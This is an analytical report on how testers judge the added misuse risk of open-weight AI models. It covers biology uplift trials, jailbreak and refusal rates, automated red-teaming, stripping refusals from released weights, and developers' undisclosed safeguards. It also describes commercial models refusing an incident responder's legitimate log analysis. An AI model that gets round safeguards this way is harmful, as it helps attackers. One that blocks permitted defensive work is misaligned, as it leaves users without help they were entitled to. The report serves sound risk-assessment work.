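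Reflection compared Beam with 12 open models on biology. Eight are Chinese: Kimi K2.6 and K3, GLM-5.2 and 5.3, Qwen 3.8 Max, and three versions of DeepSeek V4 and V4.1. The other four are gpt-oss-120b, Inkling, Meta's Muse Glimmer and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Beam came eighth of the 13 on two tests of general biology. It came first, with 61%, on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, but five models scored between 60% and 61%.

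How strong Beam looks on that last test depends heavily on the comparison. According to SecureBio, which developed the test, a score of 31% is above the median for expert biologists answering questions in their own fields. All 13 models scored at least 48%. Beam is very strong compared with experts, but it adds a fraction of a percentage point over the other open models.

Reflection also ran a trial with people. An outside firm recruited participants who had no science or engineering background and no education beyond undergraduate level. Ten used a pre-launch version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, without knowing which model they had. They had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus in a laboratory, with no help except the model, and the trial involved no laboratory work. An expert marked each plan against 14 weighted criteria, and part of the score depended on how far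 the plan got through the necessary sequence of steps.

The Kimi group's mean score was 6.6 and the Beam group's was 0.4, but eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without that person, the Kimi group's mean would have been about 1.1.

This difference could easily be luck. Three of the 20 participants scored above zero. If the choice of model made no difference, at least two of those three would be in the Kimi group half the time, because the groups were the same size. Reflection says the result is not statistically significant and treats it as one piece of evidence among several.

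It still draws one conclusion that the trial cannot support, namely that neither model offers novices material help with biological weapons. No third group worked with only a search engine, so the trial cannot show how much either model adds to what people could do without AI. Ten people per group are also too few to rule out occasional successes, and even a rare success is worrying with a virus that might start a pandemic. If a quarter of all novices could get a good plan out of Beam, a group of ten would still contain no successes about one time in eighteen. One of the ten novices using Kimi K3 did get a fairly high score, and the true share of novices who would do so could be below 1% or above 40%.

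If the gap is real, it could come from a difference in ability or in refusals. Kimi K3 outscored Beam on advanced biology questions, 47.9% to 37.9%, and did better on a multi-step DNA design task, so it may simply be better at planning. But the two models were nearly level on the pathogen test, and in Reflection's own conversation tests Beam refused 83% of harmful requests about biological weapons, against 63% for K3. A novice who meets a refusal and does not know how to get around it may well score zero.

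The trial's published results do not distinguish between the two explanations. Reflection could do so by counting the refusals in the participants' conversations, or by repeating the trial with versions of both models that no longer refuse. The answer matters more on this view than on most. Reflection calls the result a slight "relative safety advantage" for Beam, but if that advantage comes from refusals, anyone who assumes that attackers remove them can't count it.

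Scores and trials also don't measure the cost of using a model. Reflection advertises that Beam needs three to four times less computing power to run than many models of its class. That helps ordinary customers, but it also lets some people run a model of this quality who could not afford to before. Beam could therefore add risk without scoring higher than its rivals on any test.

### How total risk can rise while no release adds any

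The main objection to this view concerns what happens over many releases. In an invented example, every attacker uses the most helpful model available, and careful developers have agreed to treat a release as adding no material risk if it is at most 10% more useful for attacks than the riskiest model already public.

| Release, in order | Successful attacks per 1,000 attempts | Change from the riskiest earlier model | Outcome under the rule |
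|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 10 | | |
| Model A, documented | 11 | +10% | Passes |
| Model B, documented | 12 | +9% | Passes |
| Model C, undocumented | 30 | +150% | Its developer makes no comparison |
| Model D, documented | 30 | 0% | Passes |
| Model E, documented | 33 | +10% | Passes |

Successful attacks have more than tripled, yet every developer that followed the rule can truthfully report that its release made no material difference. Small steps would be enough to cause trouble even without Model C, since eight increases of 10% more than double the risk. Model C causes a worse problem, because its developer has no safety documents, yet its release sets the standard for developers that publish theirs. Model D would have failed badly a week earlier, and it passes only because a less careful company released first.

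The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the gradual version a "boiling frog" scenario, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats the warning that acceptable steps can compound. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises the second problem. It rejects using every available model as a baseline because some widely available models lack sufficient safeguards. Reflection's definition of a "Critical" hacking risk, the rating for a decisive contribution to a severe attack, allows such a baseline. It counts only harm that would not have been possible with an open model already released or "a frontier model without robust mitigations".

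Something like the arrival of Model C happened during the testing of gpt-oss. OpenAI at first compared its model mainly with R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the version trained for misuse generally did better than R1-0528 on biology. Then Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2. OpenAI added both to the comparison and cited their scores as confirmation that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the field. OpenAI may well have reached the same conclusion without them, but the two releases made it easier to draw.

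Models that pass the comparison also become part of the baseline for later models. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) justifies the release of a coding model by comparing it with three open models, including gpt-oss. Reflection's 12 comparison models include both gpt-oss and Inkling. Developers who rely on such comparisons don't have to check how much the capabilities of the whole group have changed. This doesn't prove that the total risk has risen, since a new model can match the old ones without exceeding them.

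Supporters of the view have a good reply about Model D. Once C is public, attackers can already use it to get 30 successes per 1,000 attempts. Any danger to the public therefore comes from C, and withholding D protects no one. It only deprives ordinary users and defenders of a useful model.

They can deal with the gradual rise by adding a fixed limit. The 2025 edition of the international report recommends this approach, in which developers or regulators decide how much risk is tolerable before comparing releases. With a limit of 20 successes per 1,000 attempts, A and B still pass, while D and E fail whatever the developer of C does. Stopping D achieves little, as argued in the reply, but stopping E prevents an increase that the comparison alone would have allowed. A model that fails could still pass later if better defences lowered the number of attacks that succeed with it.

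OpenAI's two questions roughly follow this plan, with the High level as the limit and other open models as the comparison. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that developers should also weigh absolute risk, because a series of releases could gradually reach dangerous levels without any clear jump. But OpenAI defines High by the help a model gives beyond what people would otherwise have. If that baseline includes last year's open models, the limit rises with them. To stay fixed, the limit has to refer to something that does not change, such as what a novice could do in a particular year with a search engine and no AI.

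The objection therefore shows that the comparison cannot be the only test for a release, but it is still useful as a second test after a fixed limit. Even then, a pass describes the model only as it was on the day of release. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a model that merely replicates cheap and accessible capabilities adds minimal risk, but a comparison at release cannot determine how much harm will follow, because other people can later train the model in ways that further weaken its protections.

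### People who cannot remove the refusals

The assumption that refusals are already gone fits some attackers much better than others. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) criticises developers for often leaving their assumptions about attackers unstated or inconsistent, and proposes describing each attacker by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

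The developers discussed here do state their assumptions, which differ widely. OpenAI imagined a skilled attacker with millions of dollars to spend. Meta assumed that the person misusing its coding model is not an expert in developing language models, so it did not test what further training could do, though it says a fuller assessment would. Reflection's trial used people with no scientific training. A finding of "no added risk" therefore means something different in each case.

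Refusals do seem to hinder someone who can only type requests. The testing firm Gray Swan attacked Beam with an automated system that could make up to 200 attempts at each task. According to Reflection, the attacks succeeded on fewer than half of the biological and chemical weapons tasks, but on most of the tasks in other areas, including hacking. An unskilled person working by hand would probably do worse than a program built for the job.

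But an unskilled person doesn't have to do the removal themselves. Wallace and colleagues point out that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models, and one skilled volunteer can do the work for thousands of others. An unskilled person would still have to find such a version and run it, and how hard that is depends on the model's size. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single high-end chip, while Beam has more than four times as many parameters.

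Most people use a model on someone else's servers, where system-level safeguards can still work. Thinking Machines notes that these safeguards can work even when the host lets customers train the model on their own data. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that the developer of an open model could arrange some of these safeguards with the companies that host it. A host that offers an uncensored version would undo the benefit.

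The two-world comparison can account for all this if testers estimate success separately for each kind of attacker. A tester who removes the refusals from Kimi K3 and reports one score has measured the danger from a skilled group that has the weights, but has probably overstated the danger from someone typing requests into a hosted service.

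## What a developer's silence proves

Testers can compare a model with its rivals without knowing what safeguards its developer intended. But if the developer has published nothing about its safeguards, testers can't say whether one failed without making an assumption. Some people think testers should avoid that assumption and report only what the model did. Others think testers should treat the safeguard as absent until the developer shows otherwise.

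GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's ten step-by-step hacking tasks. Under the first rule, CAISI should report only that result. Under the second, readers should conclude that Z.ai built no safeguards against such tasks, and Z.ai can correct them at any time.

### The case for assuming nothing

A safeguard fails when it falls short of a requirement. If the developer has set no requirement, the tester has to invent one by deciding whom the model should turn away, which requests it should refuse and how many of those it may still answer. Two careful testers would write different requirements, and one could pass a model that the other failed on the same answers.

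The developer may also have had a good reason to leave a safeguard out, such as a model too weak to need it. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, describes special filters for biological and chemical weapons, subjects on which the model had extensive knowledge. For hacking, xAI judged its ordinary refusal policy sufficient because current models were still much worse than human professionals at carrying out a complete attack. A company with a weaker model could reach the same conclusion in every domain and have nothing to announce, so testers who held its silence against it would be penalising a correct decision.

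Refusals also get in the way of legitimate work. xAI wrote in the same card that "it is often difficult to distinguish malignant intent from mere curiosity", and it told Grok 4 to decline only requests clearly aimed at serious harm. The company, now called SpaceXAI, has since ranked needless refusals in biology as serious a risk as helping with misuse.

Z.ai defended open models in similar terms when it announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It wrote that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces" and "must also have an open shield", according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. An attack surface is everything in a system that an attacker can reach. To support the claim, Z.ai published a list of 2,436 security flaws in 269 open-source projects, as eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports, and a model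 that refused to look for flaws would not have found them.

Another argument, specific to open-weight models, is that skipping refusal training makes little difference because a determined attacker would have removed the refusals anyway, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss.

### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face is the best evidence that refusals can hurt defenders. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff wanted to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The log was full of real attack commands, and the commercial models' guardrails blocked it because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff instead ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. Running it there also meant that no stolen credentials left the company's systems.

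The widely repeated story is true, though some details changed in the retelling. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) says the company used the Chinese model to detect the attack as well as to understand it. Hugging Face credits the detection to a separate monitoring system and does not name the model inside it. It also does not name the models that blocked its requests, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

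The episode supports the first view. GLM-5.2 readily works through the details of an attack, which looks bad in CAISI's results but is probably what made it useful here. The episode doesn't show that Z.ai planned this. Although its business depends on open models, Hugging Face wrote, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to have a capable model ready that they can run themselves.

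Hosted providers can also reduce the harm refusals cause by checking who is asking. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the companies' strongest hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Such a scheme would help a company that registered before an attack much more than one that applied during it.

### The case for assuming absence

The developer knows which requests it trained the model to refuse, what its filters look for and how often they miss it. It could explain all this in a few paragraphs of the model card. Outsiders need weeks of testing to learn part of it, and they can't learn some of it at all. They could ask a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 ten thousand questions without finding out whether Z.ai's staff watch for suspicious accounts on the company's own service.

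Treating undisclosed safeguards as absent gives developers a reason to disclose them. Assuming that they exist would reward silence, because a developer with poor safeguards could publish nothing and testers could then never show that anything had failed. Drug regulators put the burden of proof on the seller for much the same reason, requiring a company to show that a medicine is safe before selling it.

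Economists argue that disclosure by some developers can push others to disclose. When the developers with the best results publish them, customers think less of the rest. The next best then publish too, and so on until only those with the worst results stay quiet. This works only if publishing takes little money or effort, outsiders can check the claims, and the people whose opinion matters to the developer are paying attention. The last condition can fail, for example, when someone choosing a free coding model never looks for its bioweapons results.

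The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* turns the idea into a procedure. It recommends that developers take five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, ideally with the attackers they have to stop and any assumptions.
2. Describe the planned safeguards, including those that keep dangerous people from getting access, those that stop people with access from getting harmful help, and whatever keeps both working over time.
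3. Collect evidence that the safeguards work, with third parties either producing it or checking it.
4. Plan regular retests, because people invent new jailbreaks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and write down why.

The AI Security Institute's later post *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds an example safety case, which is a structured argument that the safeguards against misuse are good enough. All of this depends on the first step, because nobody can judge whether the evidence is sufficient without knowing what it needs to show.

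People who would assume nothing about the developer's safeguards can also cite this document. The institute addresses it to developers and does not claim that a missing requirement means a missing safeguard. They can argue that if the first step is missing, a tester should not announce a verdict at the fifth.

The institute also suggests deriving requirements from a company's existing rules. If a usage policy forbids customers to carry out cyber attacks, for example, the requirement is that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. A tester could try this on a developer that has published nothing else. DeepSeek-V4's terms of service could supply requirements for the hosted version, but the MIT License on the weights forbids no particular use, so the tester could not derive any requirements for the weights from it. Even for the hosted version this is a stretch, because a company that forbids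 its customers to do something has not promised to make it impossible.

### What companies that publish commit themselves to

Companies that publish safety policies often don't tell outsiders much, which weakens the case for reading a developer's silence as a lack of safeguards. In December 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave Anthropic the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard can't fully explain the low scores.

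The scores measure what the companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than it promised. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, which is the worst result for someone trying to decide whether a safeguard has failed. The policies often set their limits with words like "severe" and "acceptable", without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues concluded that such vague commitments make it hard to determine whether a company has kept them. Even a tester who had one of these policies might be unable to tell whether a safeguard had passed or failed.

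### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that the code requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, any developer may sign, and the Commission will then focus on whether that developer follows the code.

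According to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has 29 signatories, which do not include Meta or the Chinese developers. Kris Yotam's wiki page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among the companies that have not signed, and xAI as having signed only the safety and security chapter. Developers that do not sign the code must still meet the binding requirements of the EU AI Act.

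The EU AI Act's duties for model developers have applied since August 2, 2025 to models that reached the market on or after that date, but the AI Office had no power to enforce them for the first year, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission announced the start of enforcement in August 2026 in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. DeepSeek launched V4, Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 during that first year, so their silence is weak evidence of how they would behave under the threat of fines.

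Under the EU code, a developer sends its framework to a regulator, the AI Office, so it could have described its safeguards there while the public and most outside testers still knew nothing about them. California's SB-53 goes further and makes large developers publish their frameworks. It also allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. Breaking a precise promise is easier to prove, so the fines give lawyers a reason to prefer vague ones. This weakens the claim that a developer has little to lose by describing its safeguards, since a paragraph that takes almost no effort to write might later lead to large fines.

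### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek, xAI and Z.ai all said more about their safeguards after outsiders had drawn conclusions from their silence or from tests.

The conclusions about R1 were severe. Amodei said it had "no blocks", and Dyos and other journalists had reported a 100% jailbreak rate. In September 2025 Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* describes this version as an update of the January preprint with new supplementary material. DeepSeek described its safeguards in detail in that material.

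On DeepSeek's own service, software compares each user's message with a list of risky keywords. When it finds a match, it sends the conversation and written safety standards to another DeepSeek model, V3. The service withdraws the answer if V3 finds a violation. The standards forbid advice on hacking and on making weapons or controlled biochemicals. Neither hacking nor biological weapons was on the list of risks that Stanford CRFM had credited DeepSeek with considering, so the paper revealed an intention that outsiders had not been able to see.

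DeepSeek also tested R1 with and without this filter on 1,120 questions of its own. It asked the questions first plainly and then with jailbreaks drawn from a set of 2,232, and a version of GPT-4o graded the answers.

| Model | Unsafe answers to plain questions | Unsafe answers with a jailbreak | Refusals with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 without the filter | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with the filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
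| DeepSeek-V3 without the filter | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |

It was wrong, then, to infer from DeepSeek's silence that it had built no safeguards. But the outsiders who had tested R1's resistance to jailbreaks were right about the weights. Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 86% of the jailbroken questions, more than twice the rate of any other model in the table. This is consistent with Cisco's 50 out of 50 and CAISI's 94% for the updated version. By then, according to Scientific American, people had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times, and none of those copies included DeepSeek's filter. DeepSeek advised anyone offering R1 as a service to build a similar one.

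The company's summary is more favourable to R1 than its own results justify. It says R1 did exceptionally well on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour, but without the filter 28.9% of R1's answers to them were unsafe, the highest rate of any model tested. With the filter, the rate was 6.6%, compared with 14.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The paper can't settle Amodei's claim, because its 28 topics don't include biological weapons. They do include cybercrime, but each topic has only 20 questions in Chinese, plus their English translations. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover* calls the safety evaluation thorough but criticizes it for being entirely static, whereas real attackers look for new ways to get past safeguards. Testing with a fixed set of jailbreaks may well make the filter look stronger than it is.

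We also don't know how much of this testing DeepSeek had done when it released R1 in January. It collected some comparison scores in April and compared R1 with a Claude model that Anthropic released in February. tech360.tv reports that DeepSeek had previously evaluated serious "frontier risks", but the paper's safety section has no results of that kind. Someone who guessed in January that DeepSeek had not finished testing R1's safety may have been right.

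### Grok 4

xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. Unlike DeepSeek, it had promised to publish something. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out that xAI had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and so had agreed to disclose its models' capabilities and the results of its risk assessments. Whatever one thinks about safeguards that nobody promised, xAI had broken its word on disclosure.

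Some critics concluded that xAI had done no safety testing. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, denied this and said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and wondered whether the tests would seem to call for extra safeguards. CyberScoop's *Why skipping security prompting on Grok's newest model is a huge mistake* reported that a firm that attacks AI systems to find weaknesses considered Grok 4 unsuitable for business use without substantial security instructions.

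The card, dated August 20, showed that Marks had asked a good question. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, the two versions of Grok 4 scored 60% and 71%, compared with 22% for human experts. xAI said it had put filters against bioweapons misuse on all its products because of this strength in biology. It reported that Grok 4 answered at most 1% of harmful requests, even with a jailbreak, and complied with 14% of malicious tasks when working as an agent.

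If xAI and Hendrycks were telling the truth, the company had tested Grok 4. The model had safeguards by August, but the model card doesn't give a start date for the filters. Outsiders still can't tell whether Grok 4's first users had unfiltered access to a model that beat experts at virology, which was the most important thing to know in July.

The card also supports the finding that CyberScoop reported. xAI wrote that Grok 4 refused far more harmful requests once the company put its refusal policy into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. It published the rates with those instructions in place but not without them.

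Even after the card came out, people disagreed about what the safeguards were supposed to do. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* discusses developers whose safety claims now depend on safeguards because they can no longer say that their models lack dangerous abilities. It calls xAI's claims dubious because Grok did not refuse direct requests about making a chemical weapon, but allows that xAI may have meant the safeguards to be narrow and that they may work within those limits. The card is consistent with this reading, since xAI's refusal policy covers requests with a clear intent to harm and its filters look for substantial help with certain critical steps, so a direct question could fall outside both. A reader who doesn't know exactly which steps xAI meant can't tell whether a safeguard failed.

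xAI has published more since. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) mentions a "new and more robust" input filter, so the company evidently thought it could improve on the old one. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) calls declining requests with clear criminal intent its most basic safeguard against malicious use. In April 2026 xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reported that the model violated the policy on 30% of malicious agent tasks and that attempts to hijack it succeeded 33% of the time. The figures for Grok 4 had been 14% and 2%. If xAI ran the tests in the same way, its safeguards for agents got worse while its documents got better.

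### GLM-5.3

Z.ai's silence about GLM-5.2 worried people because the model was good at hacking. CAISI judged that it probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at the time. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that Z.ai had not responded to a request for comment. Readers could naturally have concluded that Z.ai had no plan for dealing with hackers who used its models.

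Two months later Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls. In the meantime only selected security partners would have access to the model, in controlled environments. According to eWeek, the company said it had added safeguards that rejected malicious requests but supported legitimate defensive testing. Gabriel Wagner, who researches AI governance at Concordia AI, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights.

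The announcement shows that Z.ai had a plan for GLM-5.3. It reveals very little about GLM-5.2, because a company can "add" safeguards to a model line that already had some or to one that had none. The inference that GLM-5.2 lacked protection against hackers may have been right, but Z.ai has neither confirmed nor denied it.

Z.ai also conceded, Axios reports, that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public. The restriction on who could use GLM-5.3 therefore lasted two weeks. Any refusals Z.ai trained into the weights would have lasted longer, at least for users who left them in place, but the company has not shown how well they work. The model card for the released weights, *GLM-5.3*, has figures only for ability. For example, the model solved 105 tasks with a two-hour limit on ExploitGym, a test of building working attacks, compared with 29 for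 GLM-5.2.

Z.ai's account of its intentions isn't entirely clear either. Under the heading "Emergent Cyber Capability", the card presents the skill as a surprise that came with scaling up the later stages of training. Axios reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise. Both accounts can be true if the practice worked better than Z.ai had planned, but someone who read only the card might think the company had not been trying to make the model better at hacking.

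### How far silence should move an estimate

How much a reader can learn from silence depends on how often developers that do have a safeguard say so at launch. If nearly all of them do, a silent developer probably has none. If hardly any do, silence is normal and means little. Let p be the reader's estimate, before looking for documents, that the safeguard exists, and let d be the share of developers with such a safeguard who would announce it. If developers without one never claim to have it, the estimate after finding nothing should be:

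p × (1 − d) / [p × (1 − d) + (1 − p)]

For a reader who starts at 50%, the invented values below show how much d matters.

| Share of developers with the safeguard who announce it | Estimate that a silent developer has it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |

Chinese open-weight developers have mostly been near the top of this table, and DeepSeek turned out to have a filtering system. American companies that routinely publish system cards are nearer the bottom, so xAI's silence in July 2025 was stronger evidence, even though xAI turned out to have done some testing. The share also depends on which detail is missing. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* notes that Google DeepMind used classifiers as a safeguard but did not specify in its report that they blocked harmful outputs, so a reader who took the omission to mean that they didn't would have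 been wrong.

The estimate should change as a developer's habits change. Z.ai has now shown that it will announce safeguards when it has them and thinks they matter. If its next model is as good at hacking and Z.ai announces no safeguards, the silence will be stronger evidence that safeguards are missing than it was for GLM-5.2.

DeepSeek, xAI and Z.ai are not a fair sample of silent developers, though, because a developer that never built a safeguard has none to reveal later. Looking only at developers that eventually spoke up makes silence seem like weaker evidence of a missing safeguard than it is. For an open-weight model from a company that rarely publishes anything on safety, silence seems to justify a modest increase in the estimated chance that there was no safeguard. Concluding that there was none also requires test results.

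A regulator or a business choosing a model can refuse to give credit for safeguards that nobody has demonstrated, without deciding whether they exist. It shouldn't give credit for an announcement alone, either. Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.3 rejects malicious requests is weak evidence that the model does so, though it is good evidence that Z.ai wants it to.

In these cases, what developers said they intended was a poor guide to how their models behaved. DeepSeek's written standards forbade help with hacking, yet R1's weights gave unsafe answers to most of DeepSeek's own jailbroken questions. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests that CAISI sent it, although Z.ai had never published a policy requiring this. Even someone who knew what Z.ai intended would have to test the model to find out how much help an attacker can get from it.

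## Choosing what to compare the model with

GLM-5.2 solved 39% of the hacking puzzles in one of CAISI's tests. That score looks mediocre next to the 66% that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved, but it looks like progress next to the 32% that CAISI estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model about two months older. Neither comparison shows whether a model that solves 39% of these puzzles is dangerous.

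A developer's threat model would normally guide the choice of baseline. If a developer wrote that it was worried about amateurs getting help with a virus, testers would compare amateurs who have the model with amateurs who don't. Outside testers had no threat model from Z.ai, Moonshot or DeepSeek, so they picked their own baselines, each suited to a different question.

### Six baselines

Comparing a developer's model with the best closed model, tested with its filters off, shows how far the developer is behind the leaders. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes this gap as time for defenders with access to the closed model to prepare before anyone can download the same ability. But few attackers can get an unfiltered closed model, so the gap doesn't show what a new release adds to their options.

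The closed model with its public filters on is closer to an attacker's real alternative. A weaker open model can be more useful to an attacker than a stronger closed one that blocks the work. For example, if filters stopped nine attempts in ten, a closed model able to solve 66% of the puzzles would solve fewer than 7% of them, and an unfiltered model that solves 39% would be far more useful.

The best earlier open model is the usual baseline for marginal risk, but which model is best can depend on the test. In November 2025 CAISI compared Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with American models and with earlier open ones. On Cybench, a set of hacking-competition exercises, K2 Thinking scored 40%, level with DeepSeek V3.1 and below OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, which scored 49.5%. On CVE-Bench, which uses publicly recorded software flaws, K2 Thinking scored 50.5%, against 42.2% for gpt-oss and 36.7%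 for V3.1. A reader who looked only at Cybench would think the release added nothing and miss the clear improvement over earlier open models on CVE-Bench.

Comparing a model with human experts helps measure how rare its skills are. If a model can answer questions that normally need a specialist, people no longer have to find a specialist for that part of the work. For hacking, UK AISI sorts its tasks by the experience a person would need, from a data analyst with little knowledge of security to someone with more than ten years in the field.

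Trials with novices are the most direct way to find out what a model adds for unskilled people. Half the participants use the model and half use a search engine. Such trials need recruits, expert markers and, for biology, ideally a laboratory, so testers seldom run them. The evaluations of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro discussed here have no search-engine group.

The last baseline is a fixed danger threshold, which stays the same as models and search engines improve. For example, a government might decide that no freely downloadable model should be able to take over a typical company network unaided. Choosing and justifying a threshold is harder than ranking models.

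### How CAISI set up its comparison

In its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI ran American models in two set-ups, which correspond to the first two of these baselines. To measure capability, it ran Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their filters off. To test safeguards and agent security, it ran GPT-5.5 and three versions of Opus as the public gets them.

CAISI hosted GLM-5.2 itself and ran it without filters throughout. It used a version with lower-precision parameters because Z.ai seems to offer that version to its own users. CAISI checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores.

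Testing capability with the American models' filters off, and safeguards with them on, makes both comparisons fairer than a single set-up would. Leaving the filters on throughout would have made GLM-5.2 look closer to the leaders in capability than it was. The safeguard tests needed the filters on because the public can't use the American products without them.

The safeguard results still compare American products, filters included, with a bare model. They are a good guide to which is easier for an attacker to misuse. But filters may account for much of the American models' advantage, so the results are weak evidence about which company better trained its model to refuse. CAISI could have investigated this by also running its safeguard tests on the unfiltered American versions, which kept their trained refusals.

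CAISI's largest omission is Z.ai's own service, which may have a filter as effective as DeepSeek's for R1 or none at all. CAISI also left out companies that host GLM-5.2 for their own customers and can choose whether to add filters.

Mythos Preview, the strongest American model in the report, appears only in the capability chapters. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), explains that the company had limited the model's release to a programme for trusted defenders. Members of the public therefore could not use it instead of GLM-5.2.

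### GLM-5.2's hacking scores

CAISI used two main hacking tests. CTF-Archive has 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program to find hidden text. ExploitBench, the test built on flaws in Chrome's software, gives credit for each milestone toward a full attack.

| Model | CTF-Archive, challenges solved | ExploitBench, milestones reached |
|---|---|---|
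| GLM-5.2 | 39.3% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32% (estimated from a subset) | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.4% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.5% | 40.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 65.6% | 57.2% |

Which closed model is best depends on the test. GPT-5.5 leads on the puzzles, and Mythos Preview leads on building attacks. GLM-5.2 is nine points behind Opus 4.8 on the puzzles but reaches little more than half as many milestones on ExploitBench. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, in February 2026.

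Z.ai had chosen a more flattering comparison, placing GLM-5.2's coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model for coding, but found it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites command-line programs in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42%, while Opus 4.6 had scored 60% in an earlier CAISI evaluation. Developers can't practise on a private test, which may partly explain why CAISI's result was less favourable than Z.ai's.

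### How CAISI combines scores

To say that one model is "similar" to another across many tests, CAISI needs a way to combine them. It borrows one from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Each AI model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

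p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), work out as e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities. CAISI then stretches the scale so that 400 points mean ten times the odds, as in chess ratings:

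gap in points = 400 × log₁₀(ratio of the odds)

The CTF-Archive scores of Mythos Preview and GLM-5.2 give a simple example:

Mythos Preview: 0.656 / 0.344 ≈ 1.91

GLM-5.2: 0.393 / 0.607 ≈ 0.65

Ratio of the odds: 1.91 / 0.65 ≈ 2.9

Gap: 400 × log₁₀(2.9) ≈ 190 points

This is correct only if all 285 challenges are equally hard. Suppose half are 400 points easier than the middle of the range and half are 400 points harder. A model that solved 76% of the easy half and 3% of the hard half would score about 39%, and one that solved 98% and 33% would score about 66%. Those two models are roughly 480 points apart, even though their overall scores are the same as in the example. CAISI avoids this problem by estimating each task's difficulty.

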